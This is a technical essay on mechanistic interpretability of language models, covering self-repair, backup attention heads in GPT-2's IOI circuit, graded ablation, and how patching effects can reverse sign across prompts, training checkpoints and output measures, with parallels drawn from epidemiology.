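Self-repair was first found in the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues saw that GPT-2 small performed almost as well without its three name movers. They labeled eight other heads "backup name movers" because each passed a 2% threshold for its effect on the logit difference after the knockout. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that only four of these heads behave like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 copies the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

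In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed whole layers from a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on prompts about facts. They named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs partly cancel the output of earlier layers, and that they cancel less when the earlier layer is removed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks and whole layers to single heads and ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families.

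The response was imperfect, since removing a head usually still made the prediction worse. It was also noisy. On some tokens the response was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction, as in the last row of the table above. For some heads with sizable direct effects, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token gave almost no indication of how removing the head would change the prediction.

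Part of the response doesn't come from heads or MLPs at all. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. A head that agrees with the rest of the model lengthens the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, the divisor falls, and everything that remains counts for more. Let r be the old divisor over the new one. If nothing else responds and the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, the result that Rushing and Nanda derive becomes

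change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × direct effect

If the original logit is 12 and a helpful head's direct effect is 0.5, removing the head with r = 1.02 changes the logit by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so rescaling offsets almost half of the 0.5 drop. With r = 1.05, the change is 0.60 − 0.525 = +0.075, so removing the head raises the logit.

Rushing and Nanda checked this with heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, which have no later head or MLP that could respond. On the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, r was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with values from unrelated text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct logit even though that head's direct effect was positive. Across many layers, the LayerNorm part averaged around 30% of a head's direct effect, after they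 capped each token's figure between 0 and 100%. They advise treating this average as a rough indication.

They call the other mechanism anti-erasure. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the first also removes the reaction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A few neurons did much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head offset at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

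Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and that some of it may be a side effect of putting the model into states it never reaches on real text.

### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from the idea that a backup does little until something else fails. Their method needs a set S of primary components, which the researcher has to supply. It then scores every other component u in four steps:

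1. Remove u from the intact model and record how all the next-token logits change.
2. Remove S, and use the resulting logits as a new starting point.
3. Remove u as well, and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

A high score means that u matters much more once S is removed. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. This definition correctly gives a size of zero to adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the prediction.

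Their argument for removing S first is a proof by example. Let q be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are gone. Let b be a backup and n an irrelevant component, both with an activation of 1, and let the output be

q + (1 − q) × b

With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing b changes nothing. Removing n also changes nothing. The derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero, as is the derivative with respect to n. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, derivative and removal effect in the intact model must therefore rank b and n equally. With q = 0, the output is b, so removing b now eliminates the output, while removing n still has no effect.

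This is an OR gate, and the proof covers only a perfectly dormant backup. The proof also doesn't rule out scores that compare components with each other, and one of those does very well, as described below.

The main test used the score to pick out the eight labeled backups from the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. Accuracy was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives 0.5.

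| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (the difference between the two removal scores) | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are removed first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output, the average fell to about 0.40.

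They also measured the non-additivity directly. The logit difference on their sentences was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. The separate effects of all eleven heads sum to 0.67, but removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. The two groups therefore substitute for each other considerably. In another test, they removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

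Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers, with nothing removed, scores 0.93, so removal is less necessary than the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 suggests. The baseline also depends on what replaces a head's output. With mean ablation, removing each head from the intact model scores 0.753 and conditional co-ablation scores 0.974. Despite the method's high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight labeled backups are among its top eight heads.

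Evidence from outside the IOI backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured each head's share of the repair in twelve other combinations of task, prompt form and removed heads. The score correlated positively with this share in eleven of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads selected using the score did more damage than removing random heads. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage, slightly less than the 6.86 times for heads selected using a gradient score from the intact model.

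### A response that is already there in the intact model

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already react to the removed component in the intact model, by a fixed amount per unit of its signal. Removal, they argue, eliminates the signal and therefore the reaction, without activating anything.

Testing this required removing a component by degrees. If a component has activations of 3 and 1 on two matched prompts, the midpoint is 2, and the experimenter can set the activation on the first prompt to 2 + λ, where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the component has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the other prompt (ordinary noising), and at λ = 0 it carries no information about which prompt it is on. In general, with activations a and a' and midpoint m, the value is m + λ(a − a')/2.

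Every ablation method then corresponds to some dose. In this example, zero ablation means 2 + λ = 0, a dose of −2, well past a full swap. For a pair with activations of 2.1 and 1.9, the midpoint is still 2, but zero ablation is a dose of −20. Mean ablation is a dose close to 0 on average, but it also varies from pair to pair. Researchers who use these methods therefore apply a different dose to every prompt without choosing it.

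The other half of the experiment measures a later component's contribution E at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues set the first component to dose λ on one prompt and to the mirror-image value on the other, then replaced the later component's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second. E is how far this lowers the score for the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Their law is

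E = own + γλ

where γ is the later component's response to the signal and "own" is what it contributes from other sources. They call a component with negative γ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal weakens, and one with positive γ a relay.

The line follows from a first-order calculation. Suppose the later component's activation changes by s for each unit of the earlier one's, and each unit of the later component's activation adds w to the score. The earlier component's two activations differ by λ(a − a'). If other routes make the later component's activations differ by d, then E = wd + ws(a − a')λ, so own is wd and γ is ws(a − a'). Any smooth network behaves this way for small enough changes. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that the relationship roughly holds over the whole range from a component's normal value to its value on the other prompt.

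The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect, and these neurons received the doses. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive). Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

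The contribution of one neuron in Gemma's layer 38 changes sign along a single fitted line, from about −0.85 in the intact model to −0.20 at dose 0 and +0.46 after a full swap. Someone who compared only the two ends might wrongly conclude that a harmful neuron had turned into a backup.

The slope also tended to be steeper when the first neuron's output weights aligned more closely with the later component's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This suggests the coupling is part of the model, not an artifact of the experiment. But alignment correlates about as strongly with a component's effect in the intact model, so it isn't specific evidence for the slope.

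The law has several limits, most of which Ahmad and colleagues report themselves:

- It fails beyond a full swap, where responses level off. Many counterweights reach zero only out there, including the strongest one in Qwen.
- The two test doses lie between the fitted ones. Simply joining neighboring measurements predicted them with about a quarter of the line's squared error, so there is real curvature even inside the range.
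- They chose the later components because their weights favor or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 therefore says little about models in general.
- The slope can depend on what else is free to respond. In a test on the IOI task, the slope of head 11.10 nearly quadrupled when 10.7 was dosed along with the name movers.

A component with a negative slope can still support the answer. One component in Mistral's layer 22 has a slope of −0.083 and an "own" term of +0.302. It adds 0.22 in the intact model and 0.39 after a full swap. It counts as a counterweight, but it helps at every dose and helps more when the main signal fails, so it could also be described as a partial backup.

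### Where the two accounts conflict

The two papers' accounts are more similar than their wording suggests. In the proof by Gong and colleagues, the backup contributes (1 − q) × b. If q can take values between 0 and 1, this contribution is linear in q with a negative slope, so a perfectly dormant backup can follow the dose law exactly. Such a backup is a counterweight that contributes nothing when everything is intact.

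Ahmad and colleagues hold that the responding components already oppose the signal in the intact model, while Gong and colleagues hold that they do little or nothing there. The two views also predict different responses as the signal weakens. On the first, the response should change in proportion to the signal from the start, whereas on the second it should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then rise.

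On proportionality, the best evidence about the backups comes from Gong and colleagues and favors their rivals. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured how much removing a backup then cost:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average cost of also removing one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

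The steps are almost identical, with no sign of a threshold, but they are averages over eight heads and many sentences. If each head switched on sharply, at a different level on each sentence, the average could still be close to a straight line.

On what the components do in the intact model, the same paper has evidence for both sides. It gives the direct contributions of three groups of heads to the logit difference:

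| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 labeled backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The heads labeled as backups helped slightly before the removal and a lot after it, as expected of backups. But slightly more than half of the compensation came from the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers and as a group initially worked against the correct name. These heads seem to have compensated by suppressing the correct name less. Conditional co-ablation would tend to miss this, because its score favors components whose effect grows, and a suppressor's effect shrinks as it weakens toward zero.

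To distinguish a switch from a standing response, a researcher could ablate all three name movers at finely spaced strengths and record each later head's contribution on each sentence separately, rather than averaging across sentences. A switch would appear as a flat stretch followed by a rise, and a standing response as a slope that starts at the normal value. The end of each curve where the name movers are intact would show whether the head had been opposing the answer, supporting it or doing neither. Holding each later head in turn at its intact output would then show how much it contributes to the repair. Based on the existing numbers, I think both kinds of head would appear.

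### What changes when the name movers are removed

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each head's TIE before and after noising the three name movers, which gives a head-by-head version of this comparison. Ahmad and colleagues also ran their dose experiment on the IOI task, and the last column gives their slopes:

| Head | Label | TIE, name movers intact | TIE, name movers removed | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
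| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| 11.9 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | Backup | +0.34 | +0.36 | Cannot respond |
| 10.1 | Backup | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| 9.0 | Backup | −0.02 | −0.02 | Cannot respond |
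| 10.10 | Backup | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |

When the name movers are removed, heads 10.7 and 11.2 go from harmful to helpful. Head 10.2 is the best example of a backup in the ordinary sense, since it does almost nothing until then. Three heads that do resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) barely change, so they seem to be minor name movers that work all the time.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, as are two of the three name movers, and the third is in layer 10. Nothing the name movers write can reach 9.0 and 9.7, so the outputs of these two heads stay exactly the same when the name movers are removed. Their measured effects can change only because later components read a different residual stream.

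Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 does less harm when the name movers stop predicting "Mary". It doesn't by itself explain why the head becomes helpful. That would happen if the head suppressed "John" more than "Mary" once the name movers were gone, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't report what it attends to then.

It would be easy to call these results inconsistent with the original discovery of the backups. The experiments differ in several ways, though:

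| Study | Heads removed | Replacement | What it measures in later heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All three name movers | Average over three-name sentences | Direct effect after removal |
| Gong and colleagues | All three | Zeros | Growth in the effect on all logits |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | All three | Value from a matched three-name sentence | Change in total effect on the logit difference |
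| Ahmad and colleagues | 9.6 and 9.9 | Steps toward the value with the two names swapped | Slope of the total effect |

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that had a direct effect after the knockout. A head that had the same effect before the knockout could also pass that test, so it is consistent that 10.10 and 10.1 qualified as backups but did not respond.

The response also depends on which values replace the originals. Values from a three-name sentence remove the name movers' preference for "Mary", while a full name swap makes them prefer "John", a larger change in the signal that a suppressor reacts to. Mean ablation also removes the preference on average, but unevenly. It went outside the range between the two natural values on 8% of sentence pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6. Despite these differences, the last two studies agree closely on which heads respond. Head 10.7 has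 the largest response by a wide margin, followed by 11.2 and 10.2, and the other heads' responses are small.

Studies may also disagree about LayerNorm's role because they use different replacement activations. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is around 30%. Replacing an activation with one from unrelated text usually reduces the residual stream's norm, but a swap between two matched prompts need not. Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm divisors fixed during zero ablation on the IOI task and found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

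### Why head 9.6 reverses

Head 9.6 helps under denoising and appears to hurt under noising. In the path-patching experiment by Wang and colleagues, corrupting 9.6 sharply lowered the logit difference when the MLPs could respond but the other heads couldn't. The MLPs therefore cannot produce the reversal on their own. It requires a response from some of the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11.

Head 10.7 is the leading candidate. If it reacts to 9.6 by lowering "Mary", then removing 9.6 also removes that reaction. In both studies that measured responses to the name movers, 10.7 had by far the largest. Removing all three name movers raises 10.7's TIE by 1.52. Interaction is symmetric, so removing 10.7 must raise the joint effect of the three name movers by the same amount. Only 0.47 of that 1.52 would have to go to 9.6 to bring its TIE back to zero.

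This would also explain why head 9.6 looks helpful under denoising. The corrupted sentence mentions Alice, Bob and Carol, so when denoising inserts the output of 9.6 and the model starts to predict "Mary", head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to. Suppression by 10.7 should therefore be mostly missing from the PIE and present in the TIE.

The published numbers fit this quite well. Head 10.7 can respond to heads in layer 9 but not to others in its own layer. Among the name movers and the backups with negative INT, the interaction cancels 89% to 144% of the PIE for the three heads in layer 9 (9.0, 9.6 and 9.9), but only 43% to 77% for the five in layer 10. INT is close to zero for all three circuit heads in layer 11, which has no heads after it. The pattern is only suggestive, because heads in layer 9 have more components of every kind after them.

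Ordinary backup is a weaker explanation because, like an OR gate, it can hide an effect but not reverse it. Most of the heads labeled as backups also hardly respond to removing the name movers, or cannot respond. Head 11.2 might contribute more, since it raises "John" in the intact model and stops hurting performance when the name movers are removed.

Rescaling by the final LayerNorm is an even less likely explanation. Noising head 9.6 raises the logit difference from about 3.6 to 4.1. To cause this alone, rescaling would have to amplify the logit difference by about 13%, plus enough to make up for the loss of the head's direct effect. The final LayerNorm also acts on heads in layer 11, yet their noising and denoising effects almost agree.

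None of these studies measured the interaction between 9.6 and 10.7 alone, so the most important step of the explanation remains untested. The explanation also doesn't account for why head 9.9's TIE stays positive, even though 9.9 copies the same name and 10.7 can respond to it in the same way. If 10.7 simply canceled a fixed share of whatever raised "Mary", it could not cancel less than all of what 9.9 writes and more than all of what 9.6 writes. Perhaps 9.6 also writes something that steers the attention of 10.7 without affecting the logits much. On the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of a later head's response correlated with the overlap between the name movers' output and the weights that determine where that head attends, though with only ten heads.

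The direct test is to noise head 9.6 while holding head 10.7 at its clean output. If the TIE of 9.6 becomes clearly positive, 10.7's response to the noising accounts for the reversal. If the TIE stays negative, holding the other 23 heads at their clean outputs, first one at a time and then in groups, would show where the response comes from.

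## One patch with opposite effects on different inputs

The sign of head 9.6's effect depends on the state of the other heads, even when the sentences stay the same. A patch can also have opposite effects on different sentences. Epidemiologists use the term qualitative or crossover interaction for the same problem in medicine, where a treatment helps some patients and harms others. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) note that doctors need to identify the people a treatment harms and avoid treating them, even if there is enough of it for everyone.

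### Effect modification and interaction

*On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) distinguishes two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Interaction involves two interventions, such as giving people a drug and making them exercise. In effect modification, the experimenter intervenes only by giving the drug, then compares its effect between people who already exercise and people who don't.

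Effect modification and interaction can each occur without the other. Suppose a gene determines how well a blood pressure drug works and is more common in people with red hair. The drug's effect then differs by hair color, which is effect modification. But dyeing someone's hair would not change how the drug works, so there is no interaction between the drug and hair color.

VanderWeele's example of the reverse is a weight-loss drug for children. Let E be 1 for a child who gets the drug and 0 otherwise, and let Q and X be exercise and sugar intake, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The child's final weight is

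150 − 10E − 5EQ + 30X + 5EX

Sugar makes children so restless that each child's exercise level equals their sugar intake, which averages 0.6. If the researchers set both the drug and exercise, the drug lowers average weight by 12 at full exercise (10 + 5 − 3) and by 7 at no exercise (10 − 3). If they set only the drug, it lowers weight by 10 both in the children who exercise most (10 + 5 − 5) and in those who exercise least, so comparing these two groups would miss the interaction between the drug and exercise.

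INT and xINT are interactions because the researcher sets both factors that combine. A comparison between groups of prompts measures effect modification. If a patch works on questions about capital cities and fails on idioms, the topic may be a stand-in for something else, such as the model's confidence. A researcher can check this by changing one feature of the prompts at a time, which turns the comparison into a second intervention.

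VanderWeele's definition also requires that the treatment does not affect the variable that defines the groups. In a clinical trial, this means grouping patients by something that was true of them before treatment.

### A change of sign and a change of size

Differences in the size of an effect depend on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol show this with data on lung cancer:

| | Risk without asbestos | Risk with asbestos | Difference | Ratio |
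|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.0011 | 0.0067 | 0.0056 | 6.1 |
| Smokers | 0.0095 | 0.0450 | 0.0355 | 4.7 |

The risk difference from asbestos is larger for smokers, but the risk ratio is larger for non-smokers. The difference is the better guide to where removing asbestos would save the most lives. If two exposures both affect the risk, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so VanderWeele and Knol consider it fairly uninteresting that an interaction exists on some scale.

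The sign of an effect is more robust to a change of scale. Asbestos raises the risk in both groups on any scale that keeps the risks in the same order. The same is true of a patch's effect on a single prompt, so if a patch raises a word's probability on one prompt and lowers it on another, the effects also have opposite signs in log-probabilities and log-odds. A logit difference could still show a different pattern, because it also depends on another word's score.

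Averages over prompts are less robust. In this invented example, the average effect of one patch changes sign between two scales:

| Prompt | Probability before | After | Change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −1.65 |
| Average | | | +0.08 | −0.40 |

This cannot happen if the patch moves the output for every prompt in the group in the same direction. A weaker condition also rules it out. If the outputs with and without the patch are each sorted from lowest to highest, and the patched output is higher at every rank, the average rises on every scale. Here the patched output is higher at the top rank (0.70 against 0.50) but lower at the bottom (0.01 against 0.05).

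Paunio and colleagues (1994), in *Association of Alcohol Consumption and Helicobacter pylori Infection*, studied 451 conscripts, officers and other military personnel whom doctors in Finland had examined for stomach complaints. Among young adults, the odds of infection with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, were 5.32 times as high for heavy drinkers as for non-drinkers, but the association was inverse among older people.

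Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite this study as an example of interaction, and describe alcohol as causing infection in younger people and preventing it in older ones. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The 95% confidence interval for the young drinkers runs from 1.09 to 25.95, so the true association could be very weak. The study also relied on patients' reports of their own drinking rather than assigning it, so other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers could explain the result. Even if the effect is causal, an experimenter cannot set age, so this is effect modification rather than interaction.

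### When a model must not use a word

Rana reports a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts that forbid a particular word. Patching in late-layer activations from a run without the prohibition raised the word's probability on prompts where the model had obeyed and lowered it on prompts where the model had disobeyed.

The full dataset has 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer. The prompts include idioms, facts, common-sense questions and surreal invented sentences. To check the answers, Rana had another language model answer each prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only prompts where that model gave the word. For each prompt, P₀ is the probability of the word with no prohibition, and P₁ is its probability after the instruction not to use it. Rana selected prompts to cover the whole range of P₀, though values in the middle were rare.

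A prompt counted as a failure if the model's greedy answer (the one it gives by always taking the most likely token) contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. For the patching experiment, Rana divided the range of P₀ into five equal parts and took 50 prompts from each, half of them failures where possible. The patch replaced the residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time:

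| Change in probability | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Under 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failures | Under 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Early patches have almost no effect because later layers can still read the prohibition from other positions in the prompt. In failures, most of the effect is present by layer 23, so whatever raised the forbidden word's probability was probably in the stream by then, whereas in successes most of the effect appears only in the last two layers. Rana also converted the stream at each layer into a prediction. In successes under the prohibition, the forbidden word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, which fits the late effect of patching.

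### How much of the reversal comes from the grouping

Rana grouped the prompts by outcome, which depends on P₁. Patching after the last layer returns the model to its output without the prohibition, so the effect there is essentially P₀ − P₁. A high P₁ makes a prompt likely to count as a failure, and it also makes P₀ − P₁ small or negative. The difference between the groups is therefore not enough to show that there are two kinds of prompt, one on which the prohibition works and one on which it backfires.

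This could produce a reversal even among prompts that don't differ systematically. Suppose P₀ is 0.5 on every prompt, and incidental differences in wording make P₁ either 0.8 or 0.2, equally often. The prompts at 0.8 fail and those at 0.2 succeed. Removing the prohibition then lowers the probability by 0.3 in every failure and raises it by 0.3 in every success, although the prohibition has no effect on average.

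Success is also an effect of the prohibition, so VanderWeele's definition rules it out as a modifier of the prohibition's effect. P₀ is a valid alternative because it comes from a run without the prohibition. Rana reports the average of P₀ − P₁ by outcome within ranges of P₀, and the combined rows below weight the outcomes by their numbers of prompts:

| P₀ | Outcome | Prompts | Average P₀ − P₁ |
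|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | +0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | −0.41 |
| Below 0.2 | Combined | 1,004 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 and above | Success | 465 | +0.90 |
| 0.8 and above | Failure | 438 | +0.19 |
| 0.8 and above | Combined | 903 | +0.56 |

With this grouping, the reversal almost disappears. On average, the prohibition works well when the word was already likely and makes almost no difference when it was unlikely. Part of that contrast comes from the scale, because a probability below 0.2 cannot fall by more than 0.2. Log-odds have no such floor, so they would allow a fairer comparison.

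Rana acknowledges that the definition of failure explains part of the gap between outcomes, but argues that it does not explain the negative sign at low P₀. The definition probably does explain most of that sign. When P₀ is below 0.2, a prompt normally fails only if the prohibition makes the forbidden word the model's top choice, which usually requires a probability above 0.2. Nearly all of these failures will therefore have a negative P₀ − P₁. The definition doesn't explain why the prohibition can have very different effects on prompts with the same P₀. At high P₀, the prohibition reduced the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes, much more than a prompt needs to count as a success.

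The sign of the average effect also depends on which prompts are patched. Failures with P₀ of at least 0.8 make up 70% of all failures but only about 20% of the patched ones, because Rana sampled evenly across the range. On those prompts the prohibition did reduce the word's probability, but not by enough. For the average over all 624 failures to be negative, the 124 with P₀ between 0.2 and 0.8 would need an average below −0.46. The word's probability would then have to rise more than it did in the low range, despite starting higher, so the overall average is almost certainly positive.

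The prohibition raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, and Rana likewise concludes that in most failures suppression never takes effect. It also raised the probability in 13% of successes, or about 240 prompts, compared with 170 among the failures. Some of these increases may be too small to be meaningful, since rounding in the model's arithmetic changed probabilities by a median of 0.003 between runs.

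A better test would define success with one wording of the prohibition and run the patching experiment with another. Prompts that failed only because of the first wording would then be less likely to show a negative effect. Drawing more answers from the same prompt would not help, because P₁ is essentially the same each time. A predictor of failure other than P₀ would also be useful. Rana tested whether the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", but it did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

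### A reversal during training

A patch's effect can also change sign during training, even on the same prompts. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they do worse than chance on the IOI task because they prefer the repeated name. *Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop abstract, reports this dip in 15 training runs. In Pythia-160M, the normal activation at the second "John" hurts performance during the dip and helps after recovery. Replacing it with its value from a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery.

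Dahiya and Blondin report nearly the same changes for this model in their October 2026 paper, +0.953 and −4.123. The agreement is not independent confirmation if both used the same public checkpoints, but their paper adds several controls. They replaced the activation with random values of the same size, so that no other name could enter from another sentence, and did the same at other positions:

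| Position replaced with random values | Change at the lowest point | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The other name | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The token after the first mention | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The effect reverses only at the second mention. The reversal comes from losing what the model had stored there, since random values reverse it as well as values from a matched sentence do. *Detection Without Suppression* also includes a position control, which produced a change of exactly 0.000. If that position comes before the second "John", the change had to be zero, because these models process text from left to right and the activations before the changed name are identical in both sentences.

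The objection to Rana's grouping does not apply here. Dahiya and Blondin chose the early checkpoint because it had the lowest accuracy, but the dip is not an accident of selection. They chose the checkpoint using one set of names and confirmed the dip with another. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting parameters.

The model's original preference does not fully explain the sign of the patch's effect. It could explain the change in logit difference, which the matched patch moves from −0.753 to +0.200 at the lowest point and from +3.790 to −0.333 after training. In both cases the patch leaves the model close to neutral, so the change must have the opposite sign to the original preference. But on the Greater-Than task, Pythia-410M was already slightly better than chance early in training, with 55% accuracy, and replacing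 the activation at the starting year still improved its score by 0.097. After training, the same patch lowered the score by 0.667.

For the IOI task, Dahiya and Blondin trace the reversal to two processes that develop at different times. At the low point, a set of heads already copies the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.804 in Pythia-160M. Changing the name that these heads read at its first mention shifted their contribution toward the new name, which is good evidence that they copy.

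The head that later suppresses the repeated name is almost inactive at that point. It gives the second mention less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% at the end. The repetition signal therefore has little use early on, but losing it hurts performance a lot once the suppressing head can use it. *Detection Without Suppression* supports this account with simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. During the dip, they detected whether a name was repeated with 99% accuracy, although similar classifiers already reached about 89% on an untrained model.

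The difference in the patch's effect between checkpoints is effect modification, because nearly all of the model's parameters change between them and any of those changes could be responsible. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature suppressing head into the early model, a second intervention that moved the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849. To test whether this head causes the reversal, a researcher could patch the second mention in the early model after the transplant. If the head is responsible, the patch should now lower the logit difference instead of raising it.

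Similar reversals occur in larger models and in another model family:

| Model | Change early in training | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia 12B | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| OLMo-1B | +0.045 | −5.137 |

The early effect in OLMo is tiny, although its confidence interval (0.035 to 0.055) excludes zero. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that all of these models use the same heads.

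### What an average can hide

Suppose a researcher patches two heads, one at a time, on 1,000 prompts. Patching the first has no effect on any prompt. Patching the second raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is zero for both heads. For the second head, the 95% confidence interval of the average is about ±0.06, which is strong evidence that the average is close to zero but not that the head does nothing.

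The IOI heads vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the PIE across sentence pairs is larger than the size of its mean. Their confidence intervals imply these values:

| Head | Mean PIE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | +2.575 | 1.18 |
| 10.0 | +0.821 | 1.05 |
| 10.2 | +0.126 | 0.50 |
| 8.6 | −0.021 | 0.32 |

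The four exceptions are the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. Head 8.6's mean effect under denoising is small enough to make the head look irrelevant, but the standard deviation is about fifteen times as large. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, they are positive on almost half of the pairs and negative on the rest.

A large standard deviation doesn't prove that the sign varies, however. A head that adds 1 on one sentence in ten and nothing on the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, yet its effect is never negative. The figure of 22 out of 26 therefore shows that the means describe individual sentences poorly, but not how many heads have opposite effects on different sentences.

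A patching experiment already gives the effect on each prompt, so researchers can check directly whether the sign varies. A histogram is the most informative way to report these effects. Where space is short, researchers should report the mean with the standard deviation and the shares of prompts on which the effect is positive, negative and too small to distinguish from rounding error.

If the histogram shows effects on both sides of zero, the researcher can look for a feature of the prompts that separates them. The feature should be fixed before the intervention, like the sentence template, the order of the names or the model's original confidence. With enough candidates, some feature will separate the prompts by chance, so it is safer to choose the feature using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. To show a reversal, the two groups' confidence intervals must lie on opposite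 sides of zero. A statistically significant difference between the groups is not enough, because both effects could have the same sign. The report should also give the number of prompts in each group and how the researcher sampled them, because changing the proportions of the groups can change the sign of the overall average.

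## Reversals produced by the measurement

When a patch has opposite effects on two prompts, the model is processing the prompts differently. The sign can also change for the same model and prompt if the researcher chooses another output measure or replacement value, or estimates the effect instead of measuring it.

### The output measure

Suppose a model chooses between only two names, and each of two components adds 2 to the logit difference whatever the other does. In logits, their effects add up to exactly 4. In probabilities, the result depends on where the model starts:

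| Starting logit difference | Probability at start | With one component | With both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The same pair of components looks like an AND gate from the low starting point and an OR gate from the higher one, although the two don't interact in logits.

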